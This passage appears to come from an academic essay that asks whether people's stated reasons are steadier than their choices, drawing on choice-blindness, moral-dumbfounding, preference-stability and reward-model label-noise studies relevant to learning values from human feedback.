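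Dietrich and List reply that the list P is a hypothesis, which the modeller has to defend. They compare choosing it to choosing the variables for a regression. The list can be generous but not unreasonable, and including every logically possible property would be bad methodology. They also require that M stay the same in any two contexts with the same context properties, so nobody can posit a change of motive without identifying a difference in context that could explain it. If Nora sees the same card under the same conditions on both days and still switches, the model must treat the two patients as tied, or someone has to identify a difference between the two days.

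To answer the charge that the theory can't be falsified, Dietrich and List name three things it needs to make predictions: which sets M are possible, which contexts produce which sets, and what the weighing relation is. With all three, the model predicts every choice, but restricting just one can be enough to give a testable prediction. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate Nora at once, she can't sort patients into more than eight levels in any one state of mind, because three properties have only eight combinations.

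This answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't establish that anyone's weights are stable. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation changes the weighing relation as well as M. Such a change would matter a great deal to a learner that relied on the relation staying fixed.

The two models of Nora do differ in what they predict when she meets someone new. Suppose she has to choose between patient A and patient C, the parent with a short wait, under the family heading. If the heading works by making M = {L, D}, then C looks to her just as B did, and she should pick C. The model with a constant M makes no prediction, because it doesn't rank {D, F} against {L, F}. If she picks A, something in the salience explanation is wrong. Dietrich and List say that in such cases one could give up the core model or only one of the added hypotheses, such as the guess about what the heading brings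 to mind.

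## The case that reasons are made up to fit the choice

Dietrich and List assume that some property of patient B moved Nora to pick B, and they hope she can tell us which one. Sceptics think this hope is mostly misplaced, because people often don't know what moved them. When asked for a reason, they look for one that would make the choice sensible, and they find it so easily that it feels like remembering. If the layout of the screen had tipped Nora towards A instead, she would have found a reason for A just as quickly, so her reasons would be no more stable than her choices.

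If this view is right, changing only what Nora believes she chose should change her reasons too. Psychologists have since run almost exactly that experiment, but the case for the view began with simpler ones.

### Explaining a choice between identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when he asked about it directly.

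In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mothers use it.

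People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had students read the scene in John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* where a baby drowns. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description had made the scene more moving. Students whose version left it out were just as moved.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people draw their reasons from a theory about what usually causes what, often one their whole culture shares, rather than from a memory of their own thinking. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the room wasn't full of people he disliked.

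If people explain their choices by applying common theories about behavior, a stranger with the same theories should explain a person's choice about as well as that person does. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. For ratings of her intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' guesses 0.98. For ratings of how likeable she was, the participants' reports correlated −0.31, and the observers' guesses were no better.

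Nora's case looks more like the intelligence ratings than the stockings. Her card lists a few features that most people would consider relevant or irrelevant to who gets a kidney, so her report could well be accurate. But on Nisbett and Wilson's account, a stranger could have given the same report, and a value learner that asked her would learn what people in general think matters. The experiment can't quite establish this, because its correlations are between group averages. A learner would need Nora to report how she differs from other people, and those correlations don't show whether individuals know that about themselves.

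Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other limits. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have named one real cause, with the word pair being another. Critics later reanalysed the data on the job application and argued that participants did have some access to their own thinking.

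### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt extends the argument to moral judgment. He describes a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that it was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention the risk of inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They say that the siblings will be hurt, though the story rules this out. Many end up saying "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

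Haidt and his colleagues call this moral dumbfounding. In their original study, 20% of participants said at the outset that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and 32% said so after an interviewer had challenged their reasons. So most people kept their verdict while giving up one reason after another, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reasons were more stable than verdicts.

Haidt's explanation, the social intuitionist model, is that a moral judgment usually begins as an intuition, a sudden sense of right or wrong without awareness of the steps behind it. Reasoning comes afterwards, mostly when other people demand it, and the reasoner defends the judgment as a lawyer defends a client, rather than weighing it as a judge would. Reasons can still change minds. One person's arguments can trigger new intuitions in another, and so can imagining yourself in someone else's position. People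 may even reason their way past an intuition by logic alone, but Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak. He presents the model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not an established fact.

The model also implies that a correlation between reasons and verdicts does not show that the reasons caused the verdicts. People who think that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion. Haidt points out that the belief could lead to the opposition, but that the data fit the opposite order equally well, with a gut feeling against abortion coming first and producing the belief. A learner that took the belief as basic would expect the verdict to change if the belief did, but it might not.

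Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that Haidt's participants had reasons all along but had stopped voicing them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 25 to the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for anyone.

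They then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. The interviewer argued that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they endorsed from a list of five fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet at the end all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the mismatch to 17 of them, all 17 agreed they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if the story were harmless.

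The students' stated reasons changed within minutes, but their beliefs about harm did not. This is more encouraging than Haidt's version for people who want to learn from reasons, since the students had stable beliefs to learn about. But asking the students for their reasons would be an unreliable way to find those beliefs, because a learner that kept only their final statements would have recorded that most of them had no reason.

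The students might also have believed in the harm without basing their verdict on it. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that endorsing a reason is weak evidence that a judgment rests on it. They require that a person endorse the reason, mention it before anyone suggests it, and apply it consistently in other situations. Few participants met all three conditions for harm, and the researchers still found dumbfounding under these stricter criteria.

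McHugh and colleagues also object to how Royzman and colleagues reached an estimate of almost zero. In a third study, 4 of 53 students condemned the siblings without believing either that the act was harmful or that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself. The researchers invited these four back, pointed out the inconsistency and let them revise their answers, after which only one still fit that description. McHugh and colleagues note that this procedure also puts social pressure on participants, in this case to have a reason.

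### Reasons as arguments for other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge the arguments others offer them. This would explain why people have an elaborate ability to reason even if it mostly produces excuses. A speaker needs support only for her own side, and she can begin with a weak argument because her listeners will tell her if it isn't enough. Listeners have to be more careful, since a bad argument could mislead them.

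Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this difference in 2016. Participants solved logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't recognise it, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when the answer it supported was wrong, so they weren't simply being hostile to a stranger.

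If the same holds for moral reasons, Nora's defence of her choice may fall short of the standards she applies to other people. A learner could check by showing her the reason a week later, presented as someone else's, and asking whether it is any good. But the choice between two kidney patients may not have a correct answer, as logic problems do, so we can't assume the check would work as well for moral reasons.

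### Swapping the choice

Two of Trouche's co-authors, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, had developed the underlying trick a decade earlier. Their experiments show choice blindness, in which a person fails to notice that someone has swapped her choice, and often gives reasons for the option she didn't choose. The 2005 version goes as follows:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two faces, and the participant points to the one she finds more attractive.
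2. The experimenter lays both photographs face down and slides one across to her. On a few trials, by sleight of hand, it is the face she rejected.
3. She picks it up and explains why she chose it.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, which applies the method to AI training data. In the other cases, they gave detailed, confident explanations for choices they had not made. The experimenter changed only what participants believed they had chosen, and they found reasons to match, as the sceptics predicted.

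But few people have a considered view about which of two strangers is better looking. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same thing with moral opinions. They gave people a survey on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with various statements, including one that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale. When the respondent turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard. This exposed the opposite statements, next to the ratings the respondent had already given. The experimenter then asked the respondent to explain those ratings. Respondents noticed between 33% and 50% of the reversals at the time, and many of those who missed one argued for the opposite of what they had just marked.

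People notice changes to their moral opinions about three times as often as changes to their judgments about faces. The procedures differ in other ways, but this is roughly what defenders of reasons would expect if some opinions have real support and others are made up on demand. Still, at least half the reversals of moral opinions went unnoticed.

Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that the effect can last. They covertly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given to a political survey, and participants corrected about half of the reversals. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to argue for them. All rated the same issues again later in the session and a week later. Both groups moved towards the planted answers, and the group that had given arguments moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.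 Giving reasons for an answer they had not chosen helped to shift people's opinions towards it.

### Fifty annotators and two hundred swaps

Wu's experiment concerns the people who compare AI outputs for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better chatbot answer in 20 pairs. For ten of the pairs, they then wrote a justification on a page that showed one answer, labeled as the one they had picked. In four of those ten, the page actually showed the answer they had rejected, which made 200 swapped trials in total.

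The annotators reported 18 of the swaps, or 9%. Of the 50 annotators, 39 reported none. Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they drew on:

| What the justification draws on | Number of trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the annotator reports the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The swapped answer | 42 | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the swapped answer contained |
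| The original answer | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus's plans, which only the original answer contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 cases in the second row are the clearest examples of invented reasons. One annotator chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. Wu then displayed the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

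But the 69 in the third row outnumber them. If we leave out the vague justifications and the reported swaps, 62% of the rest describe the answer the annotator had picked, even though the other one was on the screen. For these annotators, the reason was more stable than the record of the choice. The reason may not have led to their choice, though, because they may just have remembered what they had read.

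Some annotators probably noticed swaps without reporting them. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the manipulation although they hadn't reported a single swap while working. Like Royzman's students, they may have gone along with what seemed to be expected of them. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator explicitly said that the displayed answer was not the one they had picked, so a complaint that the answer was bad didn't count. Wu replies that unreported detection makes no difference to a developer, who sees only what annotators submit.

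This is a small preprint, and its design made the swaps hard to catch. The justification page showed a single answer without its label, so annotators had nothing to compare it with, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both answers in view. The answers were short chatbot texts about which the annotators had no prior opinion. In that respect the task is more like the one with faces than the moral survey, and its detection rate is close to the rate for faces. Language models first sorted the justifications. Wu checked the results by hand but says independent human coding of a sample would make them more reliable.

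The experiment suggests that asking annotators to justify a wrong label would seldom reveal the error. The 91% figure is not an error rate for RLHF labels, because the annotators' clicks recorded what they had picked and Wu introduced the mistake later.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu ran a separate test, without annotators, to find out how much wrong labels matter. He took about 160,000 existing comparisons of chatbot answers, reversed a fixed share of the labels at random and trained reward models on the result. He then measured the reward margin, the average gap between the reward for the preferred answer and the reward for the rejected one. The margin fell by half with 16.3% of the labels wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% wrong for a model with 2 billion.

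The margin shrinks because of the formula that links choices to rewards. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. The gap in reward is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, A still wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, but the gap falls by about half, to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05.

This is also why the usual accuracy check, which counts how often the model ranks a pair the way people did, barely detects the damage. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, and by 4.5 when 30% were. A smaller margin doesn't lower accuracy as long as the order stays the same. But the smaller model's preference flipped on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were reversed, and on 20% when 30% were. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels that belonged to the closest calls, it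 flipped on 40%.

The last result would matter most if annotators were least reliable on close calls. Wu found that language models acting as judges accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their preference had been weak, but Wu did not show the same pattern for the human annotators. Random reversals are also only a proxy for unstable preferences. To tell whether real datasets come near 16% or 33%, we would need to know how often annotators give a different label on another day.

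### Made-up reasons can be steady too

The sceptics' evidence supports the claim that people often fit reasons to choices, but it gives less support to the claim that reasons must therefore be as changeable as choices. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people take their reasons from shared theories about what makes a choice sensible, and such theories can last for decades. A shopper might pick the right-most stockings today and, after someone rearranges the table, a different pair tomorrow, and explain both choices by the finer knit. The knit wouldn't be why she chose either pair, but she may still want finely knit stockings on both days. A learner buying stockings for her would benefit from knowing this, but it shouldn't use the knit to predict which pair she would pick from that table.

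A person can therefore endorse a made-up reason and keep repeating it. The reason can also serve as the kind of justification Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, even if the shopper was wrong about why she chose a particular pair.

The political surveys make this defence of made-up reasons harder to accept. People in them also came to hold the view they had defended, and many would have repeated it a week later, but they held it because an experimenter had altered their answers. A learner that asked them twice after the experiment could have found a consistent opinion with arguments to support it.

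Asking people whether they have changed their minds may not help either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinion and shifted towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. The shift could be detected only because the students had also given their opinions the week before.

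## Whether choices and reasons hold over time

To find out whether choices or reasons last, we have to ask the same people more than once, as Bem and McConnell did. Researchers have often done this with choices, less often with reasons, and rarely with both together.

### The same patients again

The six pairs of patients that Keswani and colleagues repeated differed in difficulty. In two pairs, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In two more, including Nora's, two features favored each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favored each. Participants saw every pair twice per session, with the rows shuffled and the patients on random sides of the screen. They changed their answers least on the lopsided pairs and more on the pairs with more trade-offs, so the rate of changed answers ranged from 6% to 20%.

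If Nora gives her usual answer to a pair eight times out of ten, her response stability is 80%. The usual answer is the more common one, so stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who chose by coin toss ten times would average about 62%. A 20% rate of changed answers is roughly half the 38% that guessing would produce.

Several of the same researchers had already run two smaller experiments, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They analysed answers from 19 people in one and 52 in the other, given in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested pairs. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

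Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. A confirmation window appeared after each choice, and participants went back to change their answer in under 2% of cases. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one contested pair). Participants were least consistent when their other choices implied that they scored the two patients nearly equally. Some may have been indifferent, in which case they could pick either patient without changing their minds.

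Close calls reveal the most about a person's weights, so a learner can't solve the problem by discarding them. If Nora prefers a patient who is better off on seven of eight features, her choice shows very little about how she weighs a patient's children against their crimes.

### Unsteady people and unsteady models

Keswani and colleagues also compared the models they had fitted to each session's 60 choices. Their measure of model stability corrects for chance:

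model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two of Nora's models agree on 85% of pairs, and chance alone would give 50%, her model stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7.

Splitting participants at the median on both measures gives four groups, whose models changed differently from session to session:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of the 60 choices | People | What happened across sessions |
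|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | They began with more features, then narrowed down too |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | They kept using many features, but the weights shifted |

The 153 people in the last row may have often answered at random rather than changed their values. Someone who did so could land in that row even with fixed weights, because 60 noisy choices yield a somewhat different model each time. The people in this row also decided faster than the 55 in the row above, which fits that explanation.

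Boerstler and colleagues checked how much instability the model-fitting itself creates. They created a perfectly consistent decider who always favors the patient with the longer wait, then, if the waits are equal, the one with more elderly dependents, and so on through a fixed list. Models fitted to different sessions of this decider's choices agreed on about 89% of all possible pairs, compared with about 80% for real participants. More than half of the participants' apparent inconsistency would therefore appear even in someone whose preferences never changed.

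In the same paper, models of two different people agreed on about 73% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers used all of each person's sessions to fit the models of different people, but only one session to fit each model of the same person. Models fitted to less data would disagree more even if the person had not changed.

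The larger kidney study provides some evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random error should affect two sessions a day apart as much as two sessions a week apart. For the 153 people in the last row, models trained on one session also tended to predict worse as more choices went by. Some of those people's weights probably drifted, but this doesn't settle whether a learner should follow that drift.

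All this comes from fairly persistent volunteers. Of the 1,410 people who took part, only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions.

### Reversals in life-and-death dilemmas

Moral dilemmas about killing one person to save five produce similar results. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six such dilemmas twice, about a week apart, changing only the characters' names. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). They changed their rating 49% of the time and reversed their judgment, crossing to the other side of the scale, 14% of the time. Reversals were least common (8%) in the dilemma about a surgeon who could cut up a healthy patient for organs, and most common (20%) in the one about a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poison gas towards a lone worker. A little over half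 the participants reversed at least one judgment.

The two studies count changed answers differently, so the 14% can't be compared directly with the similar rate for contested kidney pairs. If Nora gives her usual answer 86% of the time, her answers on any two days will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. The contested kidney choices were therefore probably less steady than the dilemma judgments.

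Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round a week later to find out whether they had reversed their judgments for a reason. They asked whether the participants had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with anyone in the meantime. About 16% said they had changed their mind as a result, but these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse a judgment. So participants could report no reason for most of the reversals, though Nisbett and Wilson's findings suggest that such reports may miss some reasons.

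### Kohlberg and the form of an argument

Kohlberg wouldn't have been surprised that verdicts change. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can't afford the only drug that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared more about how people argued than about whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug. One person might say he should, because his family would otherwise think him a heartless husband, and another might say he shouldn't, because his family would be ashamed of a thief. Both arguments depend on what people close to Heinz will think of him, so Kohlberg put them at the same stage, the third of six. People at lower stages argue from punishment and self-interest, and people at higher stages argue from the social order and then from general principles.

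Kohlberg held that this form, or "structure", belongs to a person's whole way of thinking. He therefore expected it to change slowly, one stage at a time and hardly ever backwards, even if the person's verdicts changed. He and his colleagues interviewed a group of American boys every three or four years for about twenty years and reported very few drops in stage.

Retest correlations for Kohlberg's interview vary widely. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite a correlation of 0.44 from a 1977 study, done before Kohlberg's group had finished revising its scoring system. With the revised system, the group reported correlations above 0.9 over several weeks. However, its participants ranged from children to young adults, and a wide spread of ages raises the correlation, because a child who scores below a young adult in the first interview will probably still do so in the second. Another measure, in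 which people explain why things like keeping a promise matter, has a retest correlation of 0.72.

James Rest's Defining Issues Test replaces the interview with a questionnaire. For each of several dilemmas, people rate a dozen considerations for importance and rank the top four. The main score is the share of ranking points that goes to considerations from the highest stages. Its retest correlations are mostly in the 0.70s and 0.80s. That is higher than the 0.66 for ratings of single dilemmas, but the test combines answers to several dilemmas, which cancels out some of the error.

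None of these figures compares the stability of a person's reasons with the stability of her verdicts. They also concern only the form of the reasons, which is all Kohlberg's coders score. Suppose Nora says on Monday that A should get the kidney because people would be outraged if it went to a violent offender. On Friday she says B should get it because people would think it heartless to leave three children without a parent. A coder could assign her the same stage on both days, although her verdict and her reason have both changed. A value learner could use her stage to predict the kind of argument she tends to make, but not which patient she would choose.

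In *Toward a More Pragmatic Approach to Morality* (2005), Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton argue that even the form of people's reasoning depends on the situation, so a person doesn't always reason at the same stage. They cite evidence that people reason at lower stages about everyday matters such as drink-driving than about the Heinz dilemma. In one of their earlier studies, people also scored lower in bars and at parties than at a university. This suggests that some of the stability in Kohlberg's figures comes from interviewing people about the same dilemmas in similar settings.

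### General principles

Knowing whether people keep endorsing the same principles would be more useful to a value learner. In the master's thesis *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, which is based on the same dilemma study, Rehren (2020) compared judgments about the dilemmas with agreement with general moral statements from two questionnaires. One statement, for example, is that people have an obligation to help those who have helped them. Rehren expected judgments about the dilemmas to be less stable, since the dilemmas are designed to be difficult.

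Judgments about the general statements and the dilemmas were about equally stable. In a sample of 127 people, 13% to 20% of judgments about the general statements switched sides over two and a half years, depending on the area of morality, and 10% to 15% did so over the following year. For the dilemmas, 14% switched over the first period and 12% over the second.

But participants judged the dilemmas again after only a week, whereas the gap for the statements was years. If people's views drift steadily, the principles were far more stable than the verdicts. If the reversals are mostly random error, though, the length of the gap hardly matters, and people are about equally inconsistent on both kinds of question. The samples also differ too much to settle the matter. In another study of the same statements, retest correlations after one month ranged from 0.46 to 0.75, while in the sample of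 127 they were 0.68 to 0.73 after two and a half years. Settling it would require the same people to judge both the dilemmas and the principles, over the same gap.

Participants in these studies also only rated principles that someone else had written. They might agree with a principle for years without thinking of it when they have to choose.

### Considerations that come and go

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman propose that most people hold a mixture of considerations for and against a policy, that a question brings some of these to mind, and that the answer is roughly their average. They tested this with a 1987 American survey in which interviewers asked about policies such as government services and guaranteed jobs, and had people say what came to mind. Many mentioned considerations on both sides, and these people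 tended to give less stable answers when interviewers asked again about a month later.

On this theory, as in Dietrich and List's model, people can change their answers without changing anything deeper, but the considerations they voice will change too. Suppose Nora has five considerations about patients A and B, three favoring B and two favoring A. Each time someone asks her, three of the five come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority. She then picks B 70% of the time and gives the same verdict on two different days 58% of the time. Any consideration she voices on Monday has a 60% chance of coming up again on Friday. The considerations she voices are therefore hardly steadier than her choices, although the five she holds never change.

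A learner could still find out what is in a person's stock of considerations by asking repeatedly and keeping a list. It would have a 60% chance of hearing any given consideration after one interview, 84% after two, and 94% after three. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the case for learning from reasons is stronger when the learner collects them over several occasions than in a single interview. However, they were interested in why answers change rather than in how often the same person repeats a consideration.

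### Asking for reasons once

Keswani and colleagues asked about reasons only at the end of the fifth session, which 132 people completed. The mismatch between the scores people gave the features and the models of their choices was largest in the two groups with steady answers. The rankings and written strategies showed no clear difference between the groups.

The poor match in the scores may be due as much to how people fill in a scale as to a lack of self-knowledge. Suppose Nora decides entirely by the number of children. She gives children the top score of 3, but also gives three other features a 1. The researchers rescaled the scores to compare them with the models, which would leave children with half of the total influence and the other three features with a sixth each. Her report would look badly wrong even though she had put the right feature first. Spreading out scores causes less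 error for people who really use many features.

Nobody asked the participants the same questions after the first session, so we don't know whether their reports would have lasted the fortnight. Kohlberg's interviews contain both a verdict and reasons, but the retest figures cover only the stage of moral reasoning. None of these studies compared how stable choices and the content of stated reasons were over time in the same people, so they don't test the claim that reasons vary less than preferences.

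### Separating error from change

A study that did compare the stability of choices and reasons would need at least three rounds. With two, a researcher can see that answers differ, but not whether people changed their views or answered carelessly in one round.

A third round helps separate errors from lasting changes of view, because people recover from errors. Suppose people have fixed views but sometimes give the wrong one of two answers by mistake, and that these mistakes are independent and equally likely in each round. If someone's first two answers differ, exactly one is a mistake, and it is equally likely to be either. Half the people who reversed between the first two rounds will therefore reverse again in the third. If every reversal were a lasting change of view, none of them would.

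In the dilemma study, people who had reversed a judgment once had nearly five times the odds of reversing it again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this to show that the changes generally didn't last. But with an overall reversal rate of 12%, it implies that only about a third of the people who had reversed before did so again, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others. This estimate is rough because their statistical model also adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, and because some participants moved to the midpoint of the scale. Taken at face value, it suggests that the reversals were a mixture of error and lasting change, with more error.

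The sociologist David Heise worked out a more general method in 1969, for answers on a numerical scale. Call the correlation between the first two waves r12, the correlation between the last two r23, and the correlation between the first and last r13. Each answer reflects the person's view at the time plus some error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in people's views. Stability is the correlation between their views in one wave and their views in another, with the error removed. Then:

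- r12 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to 2
- r23 = reliability × stability from wave 2 to 3
- r13 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to 2 × stability from wave 2 to 3

Error lowers each correlation once, however long the gap, while changes of view add up. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the last leaves only the reliability, and dividing the last line by the middle one leaves only the stability from wave 1 to 2:

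reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from wave 1 to 2 = r13 / r23

Suppose r12 and r23 are both 0.60. The conclusion then depends entirely on r13:

| r13 | Reliability | Stability from wave 1 to 2 | Why r12 is only 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.90 | Mostly error |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.67 | Mostly change |

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report correlations of 0.66 and 0.74 between ratings in successive waves, but they don't report the correlation between the first and last waves. If that correlation was 0.65, the reliability of the ratings was 0.75 and their stability over the first week was 0.88. If it was 0.55, reliability was about 0.89 and stability about 0.74.

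The method depends on several assumptions:

- The answers are equally reliable in every wave.
- The errors are unrelated to one another and to people's actual views.
- A person's view in wave 3 depends on her view in wave 2, and her view in wave 1 has no further influence.

Memory can easily break the second assumption. If people recall last week's answer and repeat it, r12 and r23 rise, but r13 may not, because they have forgotten what they said two weeks ago. If r12 and r23 in the first row of the table rise from 0.60 to 0.65, the estimated reliability rises from 0.67 to 0.78 and the estimated stability falls from 0.90 to 0.83, so the researcher would mistake some of the error for change.

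The last assumption fails if Nora turns against violent offenders for a week after a burglary and then returns to her old view. Heise's formula would tend to count the temporary change as error. That might suit a learner meant to estimate her long-run view, but she did think differently that week. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations of this assumption can bias the estimates badly, and that the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample when stability is low. With 132 people, the number who finished the kidney study, an observed r13 of 0.47 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.59, which would include the r13 values in both rows of the table.

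Heise's measure of stability also doesn't detect changes that everyone shares. In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera applies the method to a knowledge test that 74 adults took once before and twice after training in a family-planning method. If the training had raised everyone's score by ten points, the correlations would have been the same as if nobody had learned anything. Likewise, if every participant in a kidney study came to care more about children by the same amount, the method would show perfect stability, so a researcher has to check the averages as well.

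To apply this to the dispute about reasons, researchers could ask the kidney experiment's end-of-study questions in every session, then calculate reliability and stability separately for each feature's reported influence and its influence on choices. Some participants should only choose, in case explaining choices changes later ones. Two sessions wouldn't be enough. If choices followed the first row of the table and reasons the second, both would have a retest correlation of 0.60, even though people's reasons had changed a good deal more than the preferences behind their choices.

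## Whether framing and order change the reasons people give

If researchers asked people for their reasons in the same words every session, they would measure only retest stability. Different wording might bring out different reasons. To test frame invariance as well, researchers would need to change the question or the order of the cases, keep the facts the same, and check whether people still gave the same reasons.

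### Reasons to award and reasons to deny

In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) propose that people facing a hard choice look for reasons that would settle it, and that the question they are answering affects which reasons influence them.

Shafir and colleagues give the example of an earlier experiment by Slovic. One gift package held $20 in cash and an $18 book of coupons. The other held a $32 book of coupons and an unspecified sum of cash, and participants named the sum that would make the two packages equally attractive. A week later they had to choose between the packages. Since they had set the values equal, they should have been about as likely to pick either one, but 88% picked the package with more of whatever they considered more important, cash or coupons. Shafir and colleagues suggest that this gave people a choice they could easily justify.

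In their best-known example, participants imagined serving on the jury in a custody case after a messy divorce. Half said which parent should get sole custody of the child, and the other half said which parent should be denied it.

| Parent | Chosen when the question was whom to award custody | Chosen when the question was whom to deny custody |
|---|---|---|
| A: average income, health and working hours; reasonable rapport with the child; relatively stable social life | 36% | 45% |
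| B: earns more than average; very close to the child; very busy social life; often away on work trips; minor health problems | 64% | 55% |

B's two percentages add up to 119, and a majority picked B both times. If the two questions were equivalent, the percentages would add up to 100. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, explains this by compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to strengths when choosing and to weaknesses when rejecting. Parent B has more of both, so someone awarding custody looks for a reason to say yes and finds the close relationship, while someone denying it finds the travel.

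Nobody asked these jurors for their reasons, though. Shafir and colleagues use "reasons" for anything that affects a decision, whether or not the person could put it into words, and they infer the change in reasons from the change in choices. The custody case is therefore evidence about motivating reasons. The interviews with Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers are more direct evidence about stated reasons.

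### The custody case, thirty years on

Later replications have not supported the custody result. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, gave the problem to thousands of people in several countries. According to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a record of replications, the effect was small and went in the opposite direction. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) reran all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. The percentages choosing and rejecting Parent B now added up to 101.8. Two of the eight problems gave results like the originals, two went the other way and four showed no effect.

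The two that went the other way may be the most informative. The psychologist Douglas Wedell had proposed a different explanation, called accentuation. He thought people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to every difference between the options when choosing. An option that is better overall should then do better when people choose than when they reject, and one that is worse overall should do worse. In the replication, 82% of people chose a popular lottery, and 69% kept it when asked which lottery to give up. But only 9% chose an unpopular political candidate with striking strengths and weaknesses, while 29% kept that candidate when asked whom to vote against. Accentuation predicts both results, while compatibility predicts only the lottery result. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024)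 defends this reading of the data.

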